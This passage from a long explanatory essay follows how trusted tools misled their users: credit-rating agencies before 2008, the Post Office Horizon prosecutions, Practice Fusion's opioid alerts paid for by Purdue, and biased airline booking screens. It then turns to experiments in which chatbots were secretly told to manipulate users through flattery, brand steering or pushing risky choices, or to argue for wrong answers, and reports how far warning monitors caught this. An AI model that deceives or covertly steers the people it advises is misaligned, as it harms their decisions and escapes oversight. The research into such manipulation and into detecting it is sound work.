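The banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them. This issuer-pays arrangement gave an agency a reason to be generous, because a bank that disliked its rating could go to a competitor. ThinkAdvisor (2010) quotes Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, who testified that "we could not turn a deal down" and that managers' performance evaluations depended on the market share of the deals they rated. Gary Witt, another former Moody's manager, told the commission that banks threatened all the time to take their business elsewhere. Moody's revenue from rating complex products such as mortgage securities grew by 523% from 1998 to 2007.

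There is also evidence that some employees doubted their own ratings. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reports some of what the SEC found in internal documents during its 2008 examination of the agencies. A manager in one agency's CDO group hoped that everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". Two agencies had issued some ratings while questions from the analysis were unresolved, and their hiring had not kept up with the number of deals.

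Moody's chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, gives a more innocent explanation in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*. He says the 2006 loans performed as expected for several months, and that the top-rated securities would have withstood the loans' performance if the economy had not deteriorated in an "unprecedented and unanticipated way". Angelides objects that house prices had fallen only about 4% from their peak when Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007. This is strong evidence that less than an extreme crash could undermine the ratings, although the agencies may also have been reacting to falls they expected by then.

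The banks' own losses are better evidence of honest error. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS created many of the CDOs, kept large amounts of the supposedly safest layers, and had some of the largest losses. The commission concludes that they believed their own models. A bank that knew the ratings were wrong would presumably have sold as much as it could. However, the bankers who made the deals earned bonuses based on volume, so they could profit from securities that later lost their employer money.

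The two explanations are compatible, because customers can turn honest errors into a bias by choosing among them. Suppose three agencies are each equally likely to rate a bond one notch too low, correctly, or one notch too high, so that their average error is zero. If a bank publishes only the highest of the three ratings, the published rating is on average two thirds of a notch too high. If it has to publish two and picks the two highest, they are on average a third of a notch too high. CDO layers with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if banks shopped for ratings. Errors selected this way resemble approval-selected errors, except that the banks selecting them had an interest in the outcome.

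The conflict of interest probably explains why the agencies were slow to look for faults in models that brought in so much business. It explains the faults themselves less well, since banks and insurers with their own money at stake made the same assumption. In its final report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blames human decisions rather than "computer models gone haywire", but it lists flawed models among the causes of Moody's failure, alongside pressure from paying customers, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight.

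### How the correction came, and what it cost

Homeowners' payment records eventually exposed the error, because the agencies could not influence whether people made their monthly payments. By mid-2007 this ground-truth feedback was clear enough that the agencies began to downgrade mortgage securities in bulk. They downgraded $1.9 trillion of them in the year to June 2008.

The downgrades were correct, but they did great damage. Institutions that could hold only highly rated debt had to sell, and banks needed more capital for the securities they kept. Because so many had relied on the same ratings, they all had to act at once, and prices fell further. Insurance Journal (2011) reports that a Senate inquiry called the mass downgrades the immediate trigger of the crisis. A carmaker's recall of a faulty part makes the drivers who comply safer, whereas withdrawing ratings on which a whole market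 depended itself caused losses.

About four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time the commission reported, and another four and a half million were in foreclosure or seriously behind on their payments. The commission believes that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies, but it also blames heavy borrowing by banks, reckless lending and regulatory failures. Ospina and Uhlig put the total losses on mortgage securities without government backing at less than $350 billion, under 2.5% of US economic output, and doubt that losses of this size could explain a worldwide recession. Borrowing is a large part of the explanation, because the big investment banks had so little capital that a small fall in the value of their assets could wipe them out. Some CDOs were also bets on mortgage securities that they did not own, so several investors could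 lose money on the same bad bond.

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other measures of creditworthiness. This ended much of the deference to ratings that the law had required. The act also required rating agencies to maintain effective internal controls over how they set ratings, and gave US courts clearer authority over frauds committed partly abroad. It did little to change the issuer-pays model, so issuers still choose which agencies rate them.

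All of this depended on evidence that the agencies did not control. Loans kept going bad in public view, and investigators could then trace the losses to the people and models responsible. The commission's staff went through 430,000 pages of documents on Moody's alone. Governments also had enough money to rescue the banking system, so the economy survived and could be reformed. People who combine many AI-run safety studies could make the CDO builders' mistake if the studies share a flaw, but they would have no record of missed monthly payments from which to discover it.

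## The Post Office Horizon scandal and the legal presumption that computers work

The rating agencies could not hide missed mortgage payments, so the market eventually learned that their ratings were wrong. The British Post Office was better placed to defend its accounting system, Horizon, because it and its supplier, Fujitsu, held almost all the evidence about whether the system worked. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office demanded the shortfall from the postmaster, who usually ran the branch as a small business under contract.

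Some of these shortfalls were not real. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, finds in the first volume of its final report that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. The Post Office began installing the system in about September 1999 and had it in every branch by early 2002. A new version in 2010 had similar faults. Branches still use a third version, introduced in 2017. Williams initially assumed it was more robust, but says that evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters may have undermined that assumption.

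### How a shortfall became a conviction

The Post Office could prosecute people itself, without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. Between 2000 and the autumn of 2013, it prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales. It used Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing and argued that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the loss. Prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases, some after 2013. In many of these cases, Horizon was the only evidence that any money was missing.

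Few of the accused had any experience of criminal courts, and many faced charges of both theft and false accounting. Some had signed accounts that matched Horizon's figure when the cash did not, because they could not explain the gap and needed to keep the branch open. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to plead guilty to false accounting, because a theft conviction would probably mean immediate imprisonment. A guilty plea meant that no jury heard evidence about Horizon, and it gave the Post Office another apparent confirmation that the system had been right.

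Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. Another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office also suspended thousands of postmasters, many of whom lost their contracts without ever being charged. When he finished the volume, about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation.

Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon's false shortfalls, six of them by former postmasters. Williams did not have the medical evidence to establish the cause of each death, but he considers the connection a real possibility. At least 59 other people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

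### Who had to prove that the computer worked

English courts had long presumed that mechanical instruments were in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary. Parliament reversed this presumption for computers in 1984 (Green, *Computer says guilty*, 2023). Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred a computer's records from evidence unless the party relying on them met two conditions. That party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the record inaccurate. It also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

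The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It reasoned that most mistakes in computer records came from people entering the wrong data, which section 69 did little to catch. Certifying computers was also becoming less practical as they grew more complex and interconnected, and someone who received a printout from another organization's computer often could not vouch for that computer. Sound prosecutions could therefore fail on what the Law Gazette calls "technical requirements". The commission expected defendants to keep some protection because the presumption would be rebuttable. If a defendant could show that the computer might have malfunctioned, the prosecution would have to prove that it had not.

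The Post Office was among the organizations that supported the change. Its criminal law division called the existing rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption that computers work took its place in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

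In 2020, nine experts told the government that the presumption was unsafe. According to the Law Gazette, they objected that it treats a computer as either working or not working, when any computer can fail in some circumstances and not in others. This matters in court because a computer that is usually right can still be wrong in most of the cases that are investigated. Suppose that in a given year, theft leaves one branch in 1,000 with a large shortfall, and bugs make Horizon show a false one at three more. Horizon is correct for 997 branches in 1,000, which most people would call reliable. But the Post Office investigates the branches with shortfalls, and only one in four of the large shortfalls comes from theft.

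Keeping section 69 might not have saved the postmasters, however. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, and held that the prosecution did not need a computer expert. In some Horizon prosecutions, Fujitsu employees stated that the system had been operating properly, and a court applying section 69 might well have accepted their statements. The old rule rightly put the burden on the party relying on the computer evidence, but its value depended on how much proof judges demanded.

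### Why the error lasted for years

Postmasters began complaining about false figures almost as soon as Horizon was introduced. They could see the totals on their screens, but not the software or the fuller transaction records that Fujitsu kept. *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, in Solicitors Journal, notes that they were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find the faults.

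The postmasters were also isolated. Many recall that when they reported a shortfall, Post Office staff told them nobody else was having the problem. A postmaster who believed this had reason to suspect an employee, a relative or their own arithmetic before the software. Their lawyers had no pattern of similar cases to show a court.

The Post Office could see that convictions had risen sharply after Horizon was introduced. Computer Weekly reports that an average of six postmasters or staff a year were convicted before Horizon and about 52 a year afterwards, a rise of 766%. The increase called for an independent check, especially as so many of the accused were saying the same thing. It did not prove that Horizon was faulty, because the system might have been exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden.

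The presumption made it hard for a defendant to force such a check. To rebut it, a postmaster needed evidence that Horizon had gone wrong, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held that evidence, and it was difficult to persuade a judge to order its release without some sign of a fault. In *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, Mason (2020) raises the refusal of disclosure orders in cases about computer evidence and the resources a defendant needs to mount a challenge. He also criticizes a Commonwealth model law because its drafters included a similar presumption without offering evidence for it.

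In October 2010, a jury convicted Seema Misra, a postmaster in Surrey, of theft. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for records of problems with Horizon, but the prosecution did not tell them about a bug that had corrupted the accounts of dozens of branches. Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed the bug shortly before the trial. They noted that branches could lose confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known, and that it could affect court cases in which postmasters disputed Horizon's data. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew.

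Horizon's bugs began as ordinary tool errors, but the Post Office, like the Moody's committee that left wrong ratings in place, then had reasons not to correct them. It was collecting money for losses that never occurred, and admitting the faults would have cast doubt on its past prosecutions. Williams is satisfied that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could produce false figures, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He has not yet published his full reasons. In July, Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said the five remaining volumes were some months away, and in mid-November the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still listed only the first as published.

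### What the High Court established in 2019

Postmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance in 2009. By 2016 it had enough people for a joint case, and about 555 claimants sued the Post Office. Together they could pay for computer experts and lawyers that few could have afforded alone, and the Post Office could no longer treat each shortfall as an isolated event.

The judge, Peter Fraser, ruled on the postmasters' contracts in March 2019 and on Horizon itself that December. The most important evidence in the Horizon trial came from Fujitsu, whose engineers had kept a log of known errors and records of the problems branches reported and the attempts to fix them. The Post Office at first resisted releasing the log. Once it relented, a computer expert for each side examined the records, and the judge compared their conclusions bug by bug with what Fujitsu's engineers had written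 at the time.

Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust". Bugs in both the original and the 2010 version could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years. This also undermined the prosecutions, because the Post Office had argued that nobody outside the branch could have caused a discrepancy.

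The December judgment established that Horizon could produce false shortfalls and had done so, but it did not determine the cause of every claimant's loss. Computer Weekly goes further, describing the litigation as proof that computer errors caused the shortfalls for which postmasters took the blame. Williams accepts that some shortfalls probably came from mistakes by postmasters or their staff. The court's finding was still enough to make convictions that relied on Horizon data unsafe, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of them at once.

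### Where reform stands

The presumption is still in place. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it from January 21 to April 15, 2025, and said any new rule should cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detection program. The rule would exclude material that a device captures or records, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry put breathalyser readings in the excluded group, although a breathalyser also calculates its result, so the boundary may be hard to draw.

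Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69. The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be "an enormous obstacle for defendants". But she replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), that section 69 would now apply to text messages, emails and medical records, and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She was more sympathetic to a rule for cases that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence. She said the government was still evaluating the responses from 2025.

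Chakrabarti returned in March with a version that largely met this objection. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Courts would have admitted most text messages without argument. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the postmasters, told the Lords that Levitt seemed determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run, instead of through legislation. According to Parallel Parliament, he also cited a letter in which she described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and he observed that courts there still functioned. Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, complained in the same debate that the government had already had enough time to consider the problem.

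Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments, and the bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 without them. UK Parliament dates the act's text May 8. New court rules could still help by requiring prosecutors to disclose known faults early. But Arbuthnot warned that rules alone would not end the "absurdity" of presuming that computer evidence is reliable.

### Refused access, and content beyond the checker

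Postmasters could not check Horizon because the people who held the evidence refused them access to it, not because the system was too difficult for a competent outsider to understand. When experts got Fujitsu's records, they could identify particular bugs and explain how a bug had produced a false figure. Disclosure therefore made it possible to check Horizon, but it came about 20 years after the first branches received the system.

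People can also be unable to check output because they don't understand it. This may be true of AI-written safety research, even if its readers can see every file. In the March debate, Baroness Hamwee recalled wondering how a person would feel if convicted on evidence that they did not understand and that "could not be explained". Disclosure would not be enough to help that defendant. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rule-based systems from complex AI. An engineer can trace a wrong total in a program like Horizon to the instructions that produced it. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, and a defendant who won access to all of them might still be unable to find out why the model reached its answer.

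One way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine giving a capable, well-funded checker everything the tool's owner has. If the checker could then find the error, the obstacle was lack of access, which a court or regulator can remove. If not, the checker needs other evidence about whether the answer is right. An AI adviser may present both obstacles when a company keeps its records private and outsiders could not follow the model's reasoning even with those records. A disclosure order would then solve only the access problem.

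## Practice Fusion's opioid alerts: a trusted tool built to serve someone else

Horizon's bugs were accidents, and the Post Office only later had reasons to defend them. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that made medical records software, had a financial motive from the start. It took almost $1 million from an opioid manufacturer to design alerts that would lead doctors to prescribe more of the manufacturer's drugs. In January 2020, it admitted this and agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

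Tens of thousands of doctors and other health workers used Practice Fusion's software, usually for free. The company made some of its money by selling alerts to drug companies. An alert was a message that appeared while a doctor had a patient's record open, suggesting a test, a question or a treatment.

Most of this account comes from two court papers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020) contains what Practice Fusion admitted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), the formal charges, alleges more in places. Both call the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X", but in separate charges against Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, the department named Purdue as the company that paid.

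### How the alerts worked

The alerts went live on July 6, 2016. The first encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, another alert suggested a longer questionnaire about the pain. A final alert told the doctor to make a treatment plan. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

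The doctor could then fill in the plan from an alphabetical menu of ten entries. They included physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and "Opioid Therapy", with a mention of extended-release opioids in parentheses after it. These opioids enter the bloodstream slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose and death than immediate-release ones. According to its official label, Purdue's leading product was only for patients whom other treatments could not help enough.

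The menu listed opioids among many genuine alternatives and named no brands. Purdue could still expect to profit. It had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, and it expected doctors who assessed pain more often to prescribe more of them.

In March 2016, four months before the launch, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. People working on the alerts at both companies read it. The alerts departed from it, and from the federal quality measure on which the companies said they had based the project:

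| Official guidance | The alerts |
|---|---|
| CDC: prefer treatments other than opioids for chronic pain | Listed opioids on an equal footing with everything else |
| CDC: start with immediate-release opioids | Offered extended-release opioids even for patients who had never taken an opioid |
| CDC: reserve extended-release opioids for severe, continuous pain | Offered them for less than severe pain |
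| Quality measure: record a plan whenever an assessment finds pain | Asked for a plan only if the pain was chronic or repeatedly scored four or more |

Marketers played a large part in designing the alerts. Purdue's director of electronic marketing, who was not a physician, asked for a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Purdue's head of marketing wanted to see a mockup before approving the project, and a Practice Fusion salesman revised the draft to include extended-release opioids. The menu came partly from a medical journal article that warned it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. In an email to the marketing director, Purdue physicians discussed using the article's list "plus opioids?". According to the charges, a physician at each company then approved the alerts.

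In 2013 the companies discussed a more useful tool but did not pursue it. The software would have checked whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether they had a history of substance abuse.

### Did the alerts change what doctors prescribed?

The alerts appeared about 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed them in spring 2019, and each cost Purdue less than half a cent. Practice Fusion admitted that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. Prosecutors concluded from this difference that the alerts had caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions.

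That comparison is weak evidence on its own. The later alerts appeared when patients reported pain, so a doctor who treated more people in pain would have received more alerts and probably prescribed more opioids anyway. The companies' public presentation seemed to show the opposite effect, with the share of treatment plans that included opioids falling from 33.1% to 20.2%. But the alerts led doctors to record thousands more plans a month. If the number of plans doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, for instance, the number with opioids would rise from 331 to 404 even as the share fell. The presentation also left out what doctors had prescribed.

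*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) provides a better comparison. It uses Medicare records to compare 5,401 doctors who adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alerts existed with about 52,000 doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other software. The table shows the average number of claims per doctor per year for long-acting opioids, the category that includes Purdue's leading products.

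| | 2013–15, before the alerts | 2016–18, during the alerts | 2019–21, mostly after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Other doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Both groups prescribed less over time, as regulators and the public grew more worried about opioids, but Practice Fusion's users cut back more slowly. After adjusting for differences between patients and areas, Li and Zhou estimate that the alerts raised long-acting opioid claims by 5.9% from 2016 to 2018, or about 0.8 claims per doctor per year. They found no significant change in short-acting opioids, as one would expect if the alerts caused the increase.

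An increase of 0.8 claims a year is too small for a doctor to notice, but across the 5,401 doctors it adds up to roughly 13,000 claims in three years. Practice Fusion reported that 97,000 health workers had received the alerts by November 2016. The prosecutors' estimate of tens of thousands of prescriptions is therefore plausible.

The estimated effect grew to 11.6% in 2019–21, even though Practice Fusion had removed the alerts. Li and Zhou think the doctors had formed a habit. Addicted patients returning for more opioids do not seem to explain this, because the affected doctors were prescribing to more patients, not prescribing more to each one, and the effect persisted among doctors who had moved. But a habit would not obviously get stronger after the prompt disappeared, so prescribing in the two groups may also have been diverging for some other reason. If Li and Zhou are right, withdrawing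 a biased tool does not undo its influence on the people who used it. Publicity may help, since the lasting effect was smaller in states where the settlement attracted more attention.

Much less is known about harm to patients. Li and Zhou found that areas with more Practice Fusion users later had more Medicare patients in treatment for opioid abuse, but a correlation between areas cannot show which patients the alerts harmed, or how many.

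### How prosecutors could prove the motive

The contract between the companies did not reveal the purpose of the alerts. It stated that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. Privately, a Practice Fusion salesman calculated that Purdue would earn back between 5.8 and 7.8 times its spending, then told colleagues to leave the return on investment (ROI) out of the written proposal because "We'll walk the client through the ROI". Purdue's internal summary of the project defined success as an increase in extended-release opioid prescribing, and the money came from the marketing budgets of three opioid brands.

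Prosecutors could also question the people involved. VTDigger reports that Steven Mack, a former Practice Fusion executive, pleaded guilty to attempting to obstruct the investigation and agreed to tell investigators about any crimes he knew of. He had tried to do so by destroying records, according to Lexis Legal News (2021). But a scheme between two companies leaves copies of its records in many places. Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required it to publish the underlying documents, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Repository of Documents Relating to Practice Fusion, Inc.’s Resolution* (2020) announced a website with more than 400 of them.

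Although all this evidence existed, the alerts ran for almost three years. In December 2016, a Purdue lawyer expressed reservations about the alerts and considered pausing them. Practice Fusion sent documents for a legal review, but the documents did not explain the alerts' commercial purpose, and the alerts continued. A doctor could have compared the menu with the CDC's guideline and noticed the discrepancy, but would have had no particular reason to suspect that a drug company had paid for the menu.

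The settlement requires an independent organization to review and approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion can use it, so this safeguard does not depend on doctors becoming suspicious. The government also alleged that the company had made thirteen similar deals with drug companies. Practice Fusion settled those allegations without admitting them.

### Airline screens in the 1980s

Regulators had dealt with a biased tool long before Practice Fusion. In the early 1980s, American Airlines and United Airlines owned Sabre and Apollo, the two main computer systems US travel agents used to find flights. Agents made most bookings from the first screen of results, and the owners ranked their own flights above competitors' flights that often suited customers better. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for building the system.

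In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned the systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights. Owners also had to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. An inspector could check for bias by comparing the order on the screen with departure times, journey lengths and connections. The government let the rules expire in 2004, after US airlines had given up their ownership of the systems.

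Pain treatments have no such obvious order because the right choice depends on the patient. This made it harder to establish bias in Practice Fusion's menu from the screen alone, so the emails were more important as evidence.

### Chatbots with a hidden sponsor

The owner of an AI assistant can bias its advice through training, or through instructions the model receives before a conversation starts, which users normally cannot see. Selling advertisements does not necessarily bias the advice, because an advertisement can appear beside an answer without changing it. A payment that changes the answer is much closer to what Purdue bought. In 2014, a Practice Fusion employee warned a salesman that letting a sponsor influence clinical decisions had legal implications that a banner advertisement did not.

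Labels may not be enough to protect users when a sponsor influences the answer. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed that a chatbot was steering them toward sponsored products. Marking the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the effect. In another experiment, people who recognised the steering still often chose the promoted option.

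Poonsiriwong and colleagues then tested warnings on 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to use manipulative tactics at certain points, such as flattering the user or favoring a brand. For four of the five groups, a separate program monitored the conversation and issued warnings. Participants could also flag suspicious replies themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

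With no warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A brief warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Participants who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. Explaining the tactics beforehand did not significantly help. Each group had only about 30 people, too few to tell much about which kind of warning is best. Still, people who received the brief warnings resisted more often without reporting any greater awareness of manipulation, so asking users whether they feel manipulated is a poor way to find out if a safeguard works.

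More detailed warnings had a larger effect in an experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot secretly instructed to push them toward something harmful, such as taking big financial risks. Participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those who used an ordinary chat window moved an average of 15.3 points toward the view the chatbot promoted.

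After the chatbot's third reply, the other participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked its manipulative replies, and clicking a label highlighted the relevant phrase and named the tactic and the hidden aim. These participants moved only 3.3 points. Even so, about 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

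Some of this improvement may have come from telling people that the chatbot could be manipulative. Smith and colleagues did not test a general warning without the labels. They also did not test the labels on an honest chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether such warnings help people tell good advice from bad or make them doubt all advice.

The labels also relied on information that a real user would not have, because they came from a plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, stating which tactic and hidden aim it would use. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics and aims from the text of 100 replies, their agreement scored between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with the researchers' labels scored no higher than 0.11.

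Poonsiriwong and colleagues' program worked from the conversation alone, but it looked for five broad kinds of manipulation rather than a particular hidden aim. A program can detect that a chatbot keeps recommending one hotel chain, but it can't determine from the conversation whether the chain paid for this. Someone has to see the chatbot's instructions or the company's contracts to find out, just as prosecutors needed Practice Fusion's emails to explain a menu that looked like ordinary medical advice.

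Motivated error in trusted tools therefore predates AI when the motive belongs to a person or a company. AI makes it harder to detect because a chatbot can phrase its advice differently for every user, so inspectors have no single screen or menu to examine. They can still ask a chatbot the same question many times with the brand names swapped, much as they could compare an airline's ranking with the timetable. They can also demand the chatbot's instructions, trace payments and question staff. These methods would be much less useful against a motive that arose in the model itself, because nobody would have chosen it.

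## Experiments on whether people notice wrong AI advice

Scandals like Horizon and Practice Fusion are a poor guide to how often people catch bad advice, because they become known only after people have failed to catch it for years. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving some people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

### Advisers that were always right, sometimes right or never right

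Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing one of two answers to each and rating their confidence. One question was which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size. In the first two experiments, people got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

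Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in text chats of up to five minutes, and answered them again. The adviser was an OpenAI model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments), and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. To give it a track record, they had it argue for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, in two or in none, depending on the group. In every group, it agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so people could not judge it by how often it agreed with them.

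In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. They had warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong, but not that it was arguing for an assigned answer. Some participants saw the correct answer on the screen after each conversation, while others never learned it.

| Last question | Feedback | Switched when the adviser had always been right | Switched when it had been right half the time | Switched when it had always been wrong |
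|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the person had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| One the person had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The bottom two rows are the best evidence, because they come from a single experiment that assigned feedback at random to 420 students. On the last question, the students first gave the correct answer, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser then argued for the wrong one. With feedback, 67% of them followed an adviser that had been right so far and only 21% followed one that had been wrong. Without feedback, 38% followed the adviser that had been right and 48% followed the one that had been wrong every time. That last gap is small enough to be chance, so the result means that students without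 feedback could not tell the good adviser from the bad one, not that they preferred the bad one.

### What feedback can and cannot do

People without feedback did notice some of the errors. During the first four conversations of the same experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But those who resisted did not then distrust the adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

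True answers were more persuasive than false ones mainly among people who already had a firm opinion. Across all four experiments, someone who was 50% confident in an answer was about as easy to talk into a falsehood as into the truth. At 90% confidence, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. People tend to ask for advice when they are unsure, which is when the truth had little advantage. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to mislead, but those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

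People sometimes followed an adviser they considered unreliable. In the first experiment, participants with feedback rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them had just switched to its answer. They also thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely explanations for its errors, although the adviser was following instructions to mislead them. Someone who notices that an AI is wrong may therefore mistake deliberate deception for an ordinary error.

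Feedback also made people more likely to follow a good adviser when it was wrong. Among people whose adviser had been right four times out of four, those who had seen feedback showing this followed it to a wrong answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had not. Their greater trust was reasonable, because when participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. An adviser with a perfect record was probably a better guide than their own confidence.

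A longer record would not solve this problem. If an adviser is wrong once in 100 answers on average, a user who learns whether each answer was right still has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the first 100. With feedback, users can learn how good the adviser is on average, but they discover a particular mistake only after acting on it. Finding out then is good enough for directions or recipes, but too late for a decision in which one mistake could do irreversible harm.

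People also rarely get prompt, clear feedback outside the laboratory. The results of financial or career advice can take years to appear, and they depend on much besides the advice. Some questions never get a definite answer, and sometimes, as with Horizon, the people who hold the evidence withhold it.

### AI advisers compared with human ones

In the last experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and had some of them act as advisers, while GPT-5 advised the others. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. When adviser and advisee disagreed in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%.

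A good record made people more likely to follow the AI's advice but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the last conversation, 90% of people switched to the AI's answer if it had been right every time, compared with 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This does not show that people trust AI more than human experts. The human advisers were ordinary participants who knew no more than the people they advised, and in about half the conversations they had to argue against their own original answer. Their messages were typically a quarter as long as the AI's. The researchers did not tell people whether their adviser was a person or a machine, although 94% of those advised by the AI guessed correctly. The AI's advantage may come from better arguments as much as from any special trust in machines.

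People relied heavily on the AI from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed its mistakes. The researchers had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the AI more as its advice proved reliable.

The percentages would probably be different in everyday life. The questions had only two possible answers, and nothing depended on getting them right, including participants' pay. A careful user would look things up, but the researchers excluded people who admitted doing so. An ordinary AI assistant also makes most of its mistakes by accident, whereas these advisers had instructions to win the argument. All the results without feedback come from students at one American university. The difference that feedback made is therefore more informative than any single figure, and 48% is not an estimate of how often people follow wrong AI advice at work.

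### Teachers and a mark that was plainly wrong

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether professionals do better when checking work in their own field. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The list showed either four correct answers, which should have earned an 8, or one, which should have earned a 2. The researchers told about half the teachers that a colleague had suggested the mark and the rest that an algorithm had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

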